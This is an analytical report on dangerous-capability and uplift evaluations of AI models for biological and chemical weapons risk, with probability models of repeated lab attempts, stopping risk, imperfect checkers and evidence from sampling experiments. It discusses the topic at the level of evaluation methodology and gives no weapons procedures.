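# Slow, costly and unclear laboratory feedback, and how to count attempts when assessing AI help with biological and chemical weapons

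## Why the number of attempts matters in a risk assessment

A language model can write a hundred versions of a laboratory procedure in a few minutes for almost no money. Carrying one out to see whether it works can take weeks, uses up money and materials, and exposes the person doing it to accidents. This difference matters when AI developers and governments assess whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because their answer depends a good deal on how many tries they assume the person gets. A model that is right only occasionally looks nearly harmless if they assume one try but alarming if they assume a hundred.

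This section uses two terms to separate the cost of AI output from the cost of lab work. A *sample* is one output from an AI model in response to a person's request. A *bench attempt* is one physical try at a procedure in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials.

### What the assessments are and what they decide

A dangerous-capability assessment is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether an AI model can do things that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands. AI companies run these tests on their own models, using in-house teams or outside evaluators, and government institutes run them too. In an early case, the American and British government bodies for AI testing, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), jointly tested a version of OpenAI's o1 model before its release, with biology as one of three subjects. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025)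 proposes a standard for reporting such tests and describes them as a key part of companies' safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that the model answers and a grader marks. No human user takes part, so a benchmark cannot show how much better a person would do with the model's help than without it. Uplift studies estimate this difference, called *uplift*, usually by comparing a group of people given a model with a group given only an internet search engine.

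Such studies vary a lot in how close they get to a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's study, in which non-experts wrote plans on paper and specialists scored them. One group planned with a model from the start, another planned without one, and a third planned without one and then revised with one. Comparing the groups separates help in writing a plan from help in improving an existing one. Nobody made a bench attempt, so the "likelihood of success" in the results is a specialist's estimate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks over eight weeks, about half of them with AI models and the rest with ordinary internet sources. Los Alamos National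 Laboratory in the United States funded another laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for which OpenAI supplied access to its models. But even laboratory studies use safe stand-ins, and the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises.

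(A warning about the word "uplift": organisations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the British institute has malicious users in mind, and OpenAI has used the word for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. A rise in a benchmark score is not uplift in the sense used here, though it may well be a reason to go and measure uplift.)

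Mistakes in either direction in a risk assessment can have serious consequences. As Gupta and colleagues note, the large developers have published safety frameworks that tie deployment to risk thresholds, so a finding that a model has crossed a threshold can change its safeguards or whether it is released. Amazon's own study informed decisions about mitigations and deployment. Too much caution withholds a useful tool from many legitimate users, including biologists, while too little may be hard to correct, especially if a developer publishes the model's weights (the numerical contents of the trained model), which anyone can then copy and run. McCaslin and colleagues observe that such releases are often irreversible.

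Before a score can inform a decision, someone has to specify whose behaviour it represents. A *threat model* states who might attempt harm, with what skill and resources, and by what general path. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modelling as systematically anticipating how various actors might use AI to cause harm and mapping the routes they could take. Developers then build their tests around those routes.

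McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state three things in a threat model: the type of actor, the means of misuse and the AI capability that would enable it. The number of attempts is not one of them. Their worked example is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science or engineering degree and resources equal to about $15,000. That budget limits how many bench attempts the group can make, but the example does not state the limit. The limit would also differ between actors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes lone actors as gaining information from AI but still constrained by expertise and physical execution, whereas organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure. A lone actor and an organised group could therefore draw the same hundred samples from the same model, but the group could make more bench attempts.

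### One model, two scores

Evaluators commonly score repeated tries in two ways. The *single-attempt success rate* (pass@1) is the chance that one try succeeds. The *best-of-many success rate* (pass@k) is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, whether or not anyone can tell which.

Suppose a model answers a certain request correctly 5 times in 100. Its pass@1 is 5%. If each sample is an independent draw, like a roll of a twenty-sided die, then the chance that at least one sample is correct rises to about 40% with ten samples, 72% with twenty-five and 99.4% with a hundred. The engineer Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, uses exactly this die to argue that the measure flatters AI systems. A reader who sees "99.4%" takes the model to be close to infallible, and a reader who sees "5%" takes it to be close to useless, but the model has not changed between the two reports. (Independence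 is itself an assumption. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from being asked a hundred times.)

Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things, and pass@k first became popular with people who had a good use for it. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on improving models' reasoning, credits the measure to Chen and colleagues in 2021 and uses it to test whether a model can produce a correct line of reasoning at all. This is useful to know when training a model, because training may be able to make a rare correct answer more common. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, bases the choice on purpose, with pass@1 used when the first answer has to work and pass@k when a user can propose many solutions and needs only one to be right.

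Despite his complaint, Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human has to sit through the failures. For biology and chemistry, the condition about evaluators is the important one.

### Two things that both go by the name "attempt"

The hundred tries in the example above were samples, but the formula would give the same 99.4% for a hundred bench attempts. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make when reading a risk assessment, because the literature uses the same words for both. Anthropic defines a "trial" as one attempt by an AI agent at a task, which a computer can repeat overnight. The trial that Hong and colleagues ran was an eight-week experiment with people, and when they report that participants had unlimited attempts at each task, they mean attempts by hand. No rule capped the number of attempts, but the study ran for thirty-nine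 sessions of four hours, so each person had at most 156 hours for everything.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends that researchers report safety results at attempt budgets fixed in advance. Its evidence includes efforts to talk a model out of its safeguards, where each attempt is a typed request. The advice also applies to laboratory work, but the size of the budget does not. In tests on a computer, the evaluators choose the budget. UK AISI describes caps on an agent's steps, tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), time and spending, which keep tests affordable and comparable. In a laboratory, the number of attempts is limited by the person's time, money and supplies.

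A pass@100 of 99.4% means that a hundred samples almost certainly include at least one good one. To benefit from that, a person who has the samples must either recognise a good one or try them until one works.

Recognising a good sample requires a *checker*, which is any test, person or program that accepts or rejects a sample before anyone uses it. With a perfect checker, the person has a 99.4% chance of ending up with a correct procedure. With no checker, the person has to choose a sample blindly, and the chance is 5% however many samples the model writes. Real checkers fall somewhere between the two, and experiments are needed to find out how good they are.

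Benchmark scores can hide the step of choosing among attempts. The standard by McCaslin and colleagues includes an example of good reporting in which evaluators draw five responses to each question and keep the one with the highest score. This is a sensible way to find the upper end of a model's ability, and the evaluators in the example report it openly. But they presumably use the grading rubric to pick the best response, and someone working from the model's output alone has no rubric.

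Trying the samples one after another requires bench attempts but no checker. If each attempt takes two weeks, a hundred would take nearly four years. Someone who can test only three samples, and picks them blindly, has about a 14% chance that at least one is correct. This is also a best-of-many rate, with k = 3.

The financial cost follows a similar pattern. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, the AI security company Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At a 5% success rate, that is twenty times the cost of one attempt. If an attempt costs a cent, a success costs twenty cents on average and the low rate hardly matters. If an attempt costs $1,000 (an invented figure), a success costs $20,000 on average, more than the group in the $15,000 example owns. Irregular recommends the measure particularly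 for cyberattacks, where an attacker can often retry without consequence. Each laboratory attempt, however, carries some *stopping risk*, the chance that injury, discovery or loss of resources ends the effort, and the expected cost per success does not include this risk.

In software, by contrast, running a program usually shows within seconds or minutes whether it works, and automated tests cost very little. Someone with a hundred candidate programs can therefore run them all and keep the one that passes, so pass@k fairly describes what that person can achieve.

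### Slow, costly and ambiguous

People who work on these assessments often say that biology and chemistry have "poor feedback loops", meaning that it is hard to tell from laboratory work how well you are doing. The phrase covers three separate difficulties, since feedback can be slow, costly or unclear. Each limits a person in a different way, and a change that eases one may not ease the others.

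Laboratory feedback can be slow. *WetRobo* (2026), which describes a robot kit for ordinary biological laboratories, gives the everyday example of cell culture, in which someone has to feed and inspect the cells at intervals that depend on how fast they grow. A faster computer does not speed up this growth, and a student may have to wait days to learn whether a routine culture is healthy. Delay limits the number of attempts that fit into a given period, and a mistake made on the first day may not be discovered until the end.

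Laboratory feedback can be costly. *Operon-S1* (2026), a paper about software agents for biomedical research, notes that a wrong judgement in a computation means a rerun, while a wrong judgement about a laboratory protocol uses up reagents, instrument time and an experimental cycle. For example, a student who brings a spoiled preparation to a shared instrument loses both the material and the booking, and may have to wait a week for the next free slot. That is about the worst that happens to the student, since the supervisor will normally let them try again. For someone working in secret with dangerous materials, each attempt also carries the stopping risk.

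Feedback can also be ambiguous. Suppose a class follows a ten-step exercise to grow a harmless organism, and one pair of students finds an empty dish the next morning. They have learned quickly and at little cost that the exercise failed, but the dish does not show which step went wrong or whether more than one did. The written instructions may have been at fault, or the students may have carried out good instructions badly. Written instructions do not convey all the skill a procedure needs, because some of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice or from one another.

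Ambiguous results particularly undermine the idea of trying every sample, which assumes that a good sample will be recognizable when someone uses it. Suppose a novice carries out a correct procedure successfully only one time in four. If the novice tries all hundred samples once each, the chance of at least one success falls from 99.4% to about 72%, and the novice will probably discard several correct procedures. The novice could repeat each failure, but every repeat is another bench attempt. Unlike a bad roll of a die, however, a failed attempt is rarely a complete loss, because people get better with practice and a failure sometimes points to its cause. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that future evaluations measure troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately from planning. A person could be good at some of these and very bad at others.

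How much slow, costly and unclear laboratory feedback protects against misuse is an empirical question, with evidence from sources as different as coding experiments and the histories of weapons programmes. The choice between single-attempt and best-of-many success rates in a risk assessment depends on how many bench attempts a given kind of actor can make, and learn from, before time, money or an accident ends the effort. It also depends on how well that actor, with or without an AI model's help, can tell a good sample from a bad one before using an attempt on it.

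## Probability models of repeated attempts

How much a second or a tenth attempt adds to someone's chance of success depends mostly on why the first one failed. The next attempt has the same chance of success as the first if the cause was bad luck, but repeating the attempt won't help if the plan was wrong. Sometimes the person can't try again because the first attempt used up the money or put them in hospital. Each of these cases has a simple formula, and the same 5% single-attempt success rate gives very different chances of succeeding at least once in many attempts, depending on which case applies. The worked numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of real risks.

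### Independent tries

Call the chance that one try succeeds p, and the number of tries k. A try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At a 5% success rate, this formula gives the earlier figures of 14.3% for three tries, 40.1% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred. For a small number of tries, the probability is close to k times p, which gives 15% for three tries. Each later try adds less, because it only matters if all the earlier ones failed. An actor who can make twenty tries, the average number needed for one success at this rate, still has a 36% chance of failing every time.

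The formula holds if every attempt has the same chance of success and the result of one attempt carries no information about the next. People repeating a laboratory procedure don't meet either condition very well. They take the same misunderstandings into each attempt, which makes the formula overstate their chances of success. They also get better with practice, which has the opposite effect.

### When one flaw spoils every try

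Suppose that 10% of actors have a workable plan, which succeeds half the time, and the other 90% have a plan that can never work. Nobody knows which kind they have. The chance that a randomly chosen actor succeeds on a single try is 0.1 × 0.5, or again 5%. With ten tries, actors with a workable plan almost certainly succeed and the rest still fail, so the overall chance is 10.0%, compared with 40.1% if every try had an independent 5% chance. Even a million tries would not raise it above 10%.

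An evaluator who measures only single attempts sees 5% in both situations and can't tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires having the same person or model repeat the same task.

The two models also differ in how past failures affect the chance of success on the next try. If tries are independent, someone who has failed three times still has a 5% chance on the fourth. With the mixture of good and hopeless plans, three failures cut the chance that the plan is workable from 10% to 1.4%, so the fourth try has only a 0.7% chance of success.

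Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, give the general version, in which the chance of success, q, varies from case to case. The single-attempt rate is the average of q, and the best-of-many rate for k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k. For a given average q, any variation in q lowers the best-of-many rate when k is above one. As k grows, the rate approaches the share of cases in which q is above zero, which may be far below 100%. They call the remaining share, where q is exactly zero, the blind-spot floor, and more samples from the same source cannot remove it.

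Language models do fail in this correlated way. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of a small model from Meta that solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of problems. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model from a different company tended to get stuck on the same ones. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a similar plateau on 500 programming tasks, where eight tries included a correct solution for 79.0% of tasks and sixteen tries for 79.2%. (They caution that a plateau does not measure the blind-spot floor directly, since a task with a tiny chance of success looks the same as an impossible one until someone has tried it very often.)

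These percentages come from samples that are quick and easy to generate on a computer, and they do not apply to laboratory work, though the mechanism probably does. Laboratory attempts have another source of shared error, because the same person carries out every one with the same habits and equipment.

Whether 10% or 40% is the better answer depends on what stays the same between tries. If each failure led the actor to a new, unrelated plan, the tries would be independent again and ten of them would give 40.1%. But new plans from the same model may well share a mistake, and changing the plan would not fix a fault in the actor's own technique.

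### When an attempt can end the effort

Now give each attempt a stopping risk h, and suppose that it strikes before the attempt has a chance to succeed. An attempt ends the whole effort with probability h, succeeds with probability p(1 − h), and otherwise fails harmlessly, in which case the actor can go again. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second, the third and so on without limit gives

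$$\frac{p(1-h)}{1-(1-p)(1-h)}$$

With p = 5% and h = 10%, each attempt has a 4.5% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending the effort. The chance that success comes first is 4.5 / (4.5 + 10), or 31%. This is the actor's maximum chance of success, however much money and time there is. Ten attempts already give 24.6%. Without any stopping risk, an actor with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed.

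The result is quite sensitive to h. With unlimited attempts, the chance of success is 83% if the stopping risk is 1% per attempt. If the risk is 50%, the chance is 4.8%, slightly less than that of a single attempt with no stopping risk. As a rule of thumb, the single-attempt rate is a decent summary of what the actor can achieve when h is much larger than p, but the attempt budget matters far more when h is much smaller than p.

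A constant h is a simplification. Suspicion may build up over time and make later attempts riskier, while practice may reduce accidents. Running out of money is better modelled as a fixed limit on k than as a random event. *Attritions on Success Probability Models* (Wee and Nocon, 2019) treats such processes in the abstract, extending a general model of reaching a goal through n steps to processes that run repeatedly. The main difficulty in applying any of this to weapons is that nobody has good values for h.

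### When a failure does not show its cause

Most laboratory work has several steps, all of which must succeed. If a procedure has five steps and each independently succeeds 60% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.6^5, or about 7.8%.

Suppose the actor can make three tries. If the result appears only at the end, the actor has to repeat the whole procedure each time, and three runs give a 21.6% chance of at least one success. If the actor could instead see each step fail and repeat just that step, up to three tries per step, each step would succeed 93.6% of the time and all five together 71.8% of the time. Either way, the actor carries out at most fifteen steps, counting repeats. Seeing which step failed therefore more than triples the chance of success, and it also reduces the average number of steps carried out from about fourteen to about seven.

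Learning only that a run failed does little to identify the cause. Before the run, each step has a 40% chance of going wrong. After a failed run, that chance rises to 0.4 divided by 0.922 (the probability that a run fails), or 43.4%, so the actor suspects every step about as much as before. Thirty-one combinations of faulty steps would all have produced the same result, and in 72% of failed runs more than one step went wrong. Even an actor who identifies one faulty step and fixes it permanently has only a 13% chance that the next run works, and may wrongly conclude that the fix was a mistake.

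This difficulty is much worse for novices than for skilled people. If a skilled person completes each step successfully 95% of the time, a run fails only 23% of the time, and nine out of ten failures have a single cause. After a failure, the probability that any particular step was at fault rises from 5% to 22%. A skilled person therefore learns more than a novice from a failure that doesn't show which step went wrong, because fewer steps are likely to have failed.

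The 71.8% figure is an upper extreme because it holds only if every failure is immediately visible and every failed step can be repeated without starting over. Real procedures presumably fall between the two extremes, with only some steps failing visibly.

Ambiguous results also make it harder to learn. If practice raises the chance of success by five percentage points with each try, from 5% to 10% to 15% and so on, the chance of at least one success is 27.3% after three tries and 96.7% after ten. For independent tries with a constant 5% chance, the figures are 14.3% and 40.1%. The formula for independent tries is therefore not a worst case. But people can improve at this rate only if they know what to change, which they often don't after an ambiguous failure.

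### An imperfect checker

An actor who can make only one bench attempt can still draw many samples from a model and choose one to try. Suppose that 5% of samples are correct, and that the actor's checker accepts 80% of correct samples and 20% of incorrect ones. Out of a hundred samples, the checker accepts on average four of the five correct ones and nineteen of the ninety-five incorrect ones. An actor who picks at random from these twenty-three has a 17.4% chance of choosing a correct sample. This is more than three times the 5% chance without the checker, but far below the 99.4% chance that the hundred samples include a correct one.

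Iyengar derives the exact formula for any number of samples N. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted (4% here), and s the chance that it is accepted at all (23% here). The chance of ending up with a correct sample is

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one sample, and a/s is the share of accepted samples that are correct. With one sample, the actor gets a correct one only 4% of the time, since the checker sometimes rejects a correct sample and leaves nothing to use. With ten samples the figure is 16.1%, and it levels off at 17.4% as more are drawn. Once the checker has accepted a sample, drawing more adds nothing, because the proportion of accepted samples that are correct stays the same. Out of a thousand samples, for example, the checker would accept 40 correct ones and 190 incorrect ones.

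The ceiling is low because good samples are rare. For the same reason, most positive results are false when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease. A checker that never rejected a good sample would raise the ceiling only to 20.8%. To raise it to 50%, the checker would have to accept about 4% of the bad samples instead of 20%.

Iyengar's formula assumes that the actor chooses at random among the accepted samples. If the checker gives scores and the actor takes the top one, the ceiling depends on how trustworthy the very highest scores are, and could be higher or lower. A more serious objection to treating the ceiling as fixed is that repetition can turn even a slight ability to tell good samples from bad into a reliable choice. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this for errors that are independent from one repetition to the next. Iyengar allows for a checker that, having wrongly accepted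 a bad sample once, tends to accept it again, in which case repetition adds little. Experiments are needed to show how well people and programs choose in practice.

An actor can also combine checking with several bench attempts. Taking three accepted samples to the laboratory, and carrying out each one perfectly, gives a 43.6% chance of at least one success, compared with 14.3% for three samples picked without checking. In the best-of-many formula, k is then the number of bench attempts, and the hundred samples affect the result only because checking them raises p from 5% to 17.4%.

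The table compares how the chance of success grows with k when the single-attempt rate, before any stopping or checking, is 5%.

| Situation (invented figures) | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tries | 5.0% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 10% hold a plan that works half the time, 90% a hopeless one | 5.0% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Independent tries with a 10% stopping risk | 4.5% | 11.6% | 24.6% | 31.0% |
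| k samples, imperfect checker, one sample used | 4.0% | 9.5% | 16.1% | 17.4% |

### Many actors with one try each

This section has so far considered one actor, but a government or an AI developer has to worry about all of them. If 1,000 people each make a single attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, even though an assessor looking at any one of them would call the risk negligible.

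When many actors each make a single attempt, society faces a best-of-many case, in which one success is enough to cause harm. Most of the obstacles that hold back one persistent actor do not apply, because nobody has to survive a failure, pay for a second try, work out what went wrong or recognise the successful attempt in advance.

Shared error still matters, particularly if all 1,000 people rely on the same AI model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's advice is good enough to give each of them a 1% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it is useless to everyone. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the probability of at least one success drops from 63% to 10%. The expected number of successes, which is the relevant measure for total harm, remains one, because about ten people succeed when the advice works.

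Righetti (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to real populations in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, by multiplying large numbers of people by very small yearly chances. He estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI systems passed two capability thresholds and nobody added further safeguards. His 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report, and their own estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The risk accumulates over years as it does across actors. If the annual probability stayed at 1.0% for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be almost 10%, compared with 1.5% at the lower rate.

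None of Righetti's six parameters is the number of attempts per actor. Retries presumably have to be included in one of the six, the share of people who could do the laboratory work at all. He ties one of his thresholds to a randomised trial in which an extra 10% of science graduates succeed. The result of such a trial would depend on how long it ran and how many tries the participants had. If they could repeat failed work, as they could in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the trial would already measure the share of people who succeed at least once in several tries, and multiplying that by the number of retries would count them twice.

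### What published risk models assume about retries

Righetti's model belongs to a family in which researchers break an attack into parts and multiply their probabilities. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) proposes a simple model for biology, in which an actor has to pass N independent steps between intending harm and causing a biological event. More powerful actors are more likely to pass each step, but there are far fewer of them. In the main result, the likely perpetrator is still a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit.

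An invented example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor passes each step 50% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time. With fifteen steps, the expected number of successes is 0.21 for the strong actor and 0.03 for all the weak ones together. With five steps, it is 0.59 for the strong actor and 31 for the weak ones together.

Sandberg and Nelson's abstract does not mention retries, but their effect is easy to work out. If every actor gets two tries at each step, a weak actor's chance per step rises from 50% to 75%. With fifteen steps, the expected number of successes is then 13 for the 1,000 weak actors combined and 0.86 for the strong actor. Retrying single steps therefore has much the same effect as shortening the chain, and it helps weak actors most. But if actors can only repeat the whole chain, two runs leave the strong actor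 ahead, with 0.37 against 0.06 for the weak actors combined. The answer to the question in the paper's title can therefore depend on whether actors can see failures at each step.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) estimates the chance that someone succeeds by following a model's instructions, and it explicitly excludes retries. In its simplest form, the method gives every step the same probability p, so a procedure of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The paper lists as a limitation its assumption that the actor cannot check the model's facts and does not pick the best of several outputs. It also assumes that correct information is enough, which leaves out mistakes in carrying out the steps. The first assumption makes the estimate too low for an actor who can check the facts, and the second makes it too high for one who makes such mistakes, so the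 overall direction of the error is unclear.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines risk as the number of attacks per year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the harm from a successful attack. The probability of success at each stage of an attack is conditional on success at the earlier stages, which is more realistic than treating the stages as independent. At some stages, an actor can succeed by any of several routes. If the routes are independent, their probabilities combine in the same way as those of repeated attempts, so two routes with a 30% chance each give a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. But the number of attacks per year does not distinguish ten people who each try once from one person who tries ten times. These cases differ considerably if one person's attempts share errors or if each attempt carries a risk of ending the effort.

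The cyberattack risk model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses separate numbers for the actors and for the attempts each makes per year. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the work, explains that this lets the researchers see whether AI brings in new attackers or allows existing ones to attack more often. The researchers acknowledge that each step in their model either succeeds or fails, so they can't represent a partial success that makes a later step harder. This limitation would matter even more in a model of laboratory work.

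A committee of the US National Academies criticised the government's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment for treating terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, and the same objection applies to the formulas above. Someone who has failed twice may give up, look for help, or choose an easier goal, and none of the formulas includes such a choice. Part of the committee's task was to recommend how the probabilities could change as people adjust their choices over time. Adding such changes would improve the formulas, but it would require evidence about how real actors behaved after failing.

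### How best-of-many rates can hide uplift

Even if best-of-many rates capture what a persistent actor or a whole population can do, single-attempt rates are still worth reporting, because best-of-many rates saturate, approaching 100% as the number of attempts grows. Suppose that help from an AI model doubles a person's chance of success per attempt from 5% to 10%, and that the attempts are independent.

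| Number of tries | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 27.1% | 1.9 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The model nearly doubles the chance of success for someone with three bench attempts, but an evaluator who compared the two conditions at a hundred attempts would conclude that it makes no difference. Between one attempt and ten, the ratio of the success probabilities falls from 2 to 1.6, while the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 25, close to its maximum. If the consequences of success are the same in each case, the difference determines the added harm, so a shrinking ratio does not by itself mean less added harm.

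The same thing happens in the other models, though less severely. With a 10% stopping risk and unlimited attempts, doubling p from 5% to 10% raises the chance of success from 31% to 47%, a factor of 1.5. With the imperfect checker, the same doubling raises the ceiling from 17.4% to 30.8%, a factor of 1.8. For the 1,000 people with one try each, doubling p from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 86%, even though the expected number of successes doubles. Saturation hardly matters when the total probability is small, as it is in Righetti's estimates.

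One way to avoid this problem is to measure uplift by the number of attempts it saves. At a 5% chance of success per try, an actor needs fourteen independent tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 10%, the actor needs only seven. This measure does not level off, and it can be compared directly with the number of attempts an actor can make. An actor who can make eight would probably fail at 5% and probably succeed at 10%, while one who can make only two is unlikely to succeed at either rate.

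Single-attempt rates can also hide uplift when success is rare. Suppose a model raises the chance of success per try from almost zero to 1%. If fifty people in a trial each try once with the model's help, there is a 61% chance that none of them succeeds, and the trial will usually find no effect. If each makes ten independent tries, the chance that nobody succeeds falls below 1%. Repeated tries therefore help detect a rare ability, even when they exaggerate what one person could do with it. But readers can only correct for the exaggeration if the evaluator reports k, the number of tries per person. In their survey of safety tests, Ulurmak and Kurban did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts behind it was unclear.

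## Experiments on choosing among many model outputs

The worked example used invented error rates for its imperfect checker. Researchers have measured real error rates in harmless fields such as mathematics and programming, where an answer key or thorough tests show afterwards which samples were correct. They usually draw many samples from a model, let some method pick one without seeing the key, and compare pass@k with *selection accuracy*, which is how often the chosen sample is correct.

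### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. They also drew up to 250 samples per problem from a DeepSeek model on a set of real software faults. Pass@k rose smoothly on all five sets. On the software faults, it rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Automated tests checked each program, so the higher pass@k meant more faults fixed.

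Two of the sets were mathematics word problems without automated tests. For these, Brown and colleagues tried three common ways of choosing an answer: taking the most frequent answer (majority voting), taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and taking a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off by about 100 samples. On 128 competition problems, pass@k for the smaller Llama model rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000, while the selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%.

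Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to the easier, grade-school problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases, so the correct samples were mostly not lucky guesses. The reasoning could therefore have helped a good judge pick out correct answers, but the three methods failed to use it. The experiment tested only one reward model, a fairly small one from 2024, so it can't show that every judge would do as badly.

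### Tests that accept wrong programs

Automated tests can be wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. They also checked 122 problems from a competitive programming set and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions that the set listed as correct.

A false rejection wastes a good sample, but the user can draw another. A false acceptance is worse because the user stops looking. Iyengar, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *The limits of inference scaling through resampling* (2024) that false acceptances by programming tests put a ceiling on what resampling can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small. This ceiling is the one in the checker formula, observed with real tests. They also reported that the tests accepted more of the wrong programs from models with higher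 single-attempt success rates.

Iyengar repeated that last comparison with published programs from 17 models on 164 short programming tasks, using the original tests as the checker and a more extensive set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

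To see how this affects the ceiling, suppose that the weak model is right 20% of the time and the strong one 85% (both figures are invented), and that the tests accept every correct program. About 94% of the weak model's accepted programs are then correct, compared with about 95% of the strong model's. The strong model solves far more tasks, but its accepted programs are hardly more likely to be correct.

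The problem was easier to fix for reward models, which give a score instead of a pass or fail. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the stronger of two answering models passed a fixed cutoff more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. The pattern disappeared once Iyengar reset the cutoff for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. That adjustment requires answers already known to be correct.

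### Why voting is limited by the most common answer

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why the accuracy of voting levels off. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. In the long run, accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among thousands of samples will almost always pick the wrong answer, although the right one is almost certainly among them, so voting is worse than taking the first sample. If the wrong answers were scattered instead, with no single one given more than 10% of the time, the vote would almost always be right.

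Bay and Yearick tested this on a published set of answers from a very small Llama model, with 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems. A single answer was correct about 27% of the time, and for 88% of problems at least one of the 256 was correct. The vote chose the correct answer on 45% of problems with about 64 samples, and adding more barely changed this. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of problems. On the other problems the vote got right, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

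Strictly, the modal ceiling applies only to voting. A good enough judge that reads the answers can pick a rare correct one. Bay and Yearick only reanalysed old data from small models. They predict that more varied sampling would raise the ceiling, but have not tested this yet.

Their paper has a practical lesson for evaluators as well. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two samples on the same problem, then for estimating a model's average score, n samples per problem are worth only

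$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the data from Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 samples of a problem carried about as much information about the average as two. An evaluator who wants a precise single-attempt rate should add tasks rather than samples.

### When the correct answer appears only once or twice

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, show where selection fails on 441 hard geometry problems, 406 of which an existing solver program had failed to solve. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write sixteen solutions to each problem, all ending in a number. They trained a second copy of the model to judge solutions, using 31,701 examples labelled right or wrong. Every selection method chose from the same sixteen solutions.

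On average, 24.2% of solutions were correct. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised pass@k from 60.3% to 68.9%, but selection accuracy with the best of the main methods, a vote weighted by the judge's scores, rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. Replacing the solver with a model twice the size added 2.8 points to pass@16 and 0.6 points to selection accuracy, which is within the margin of error.

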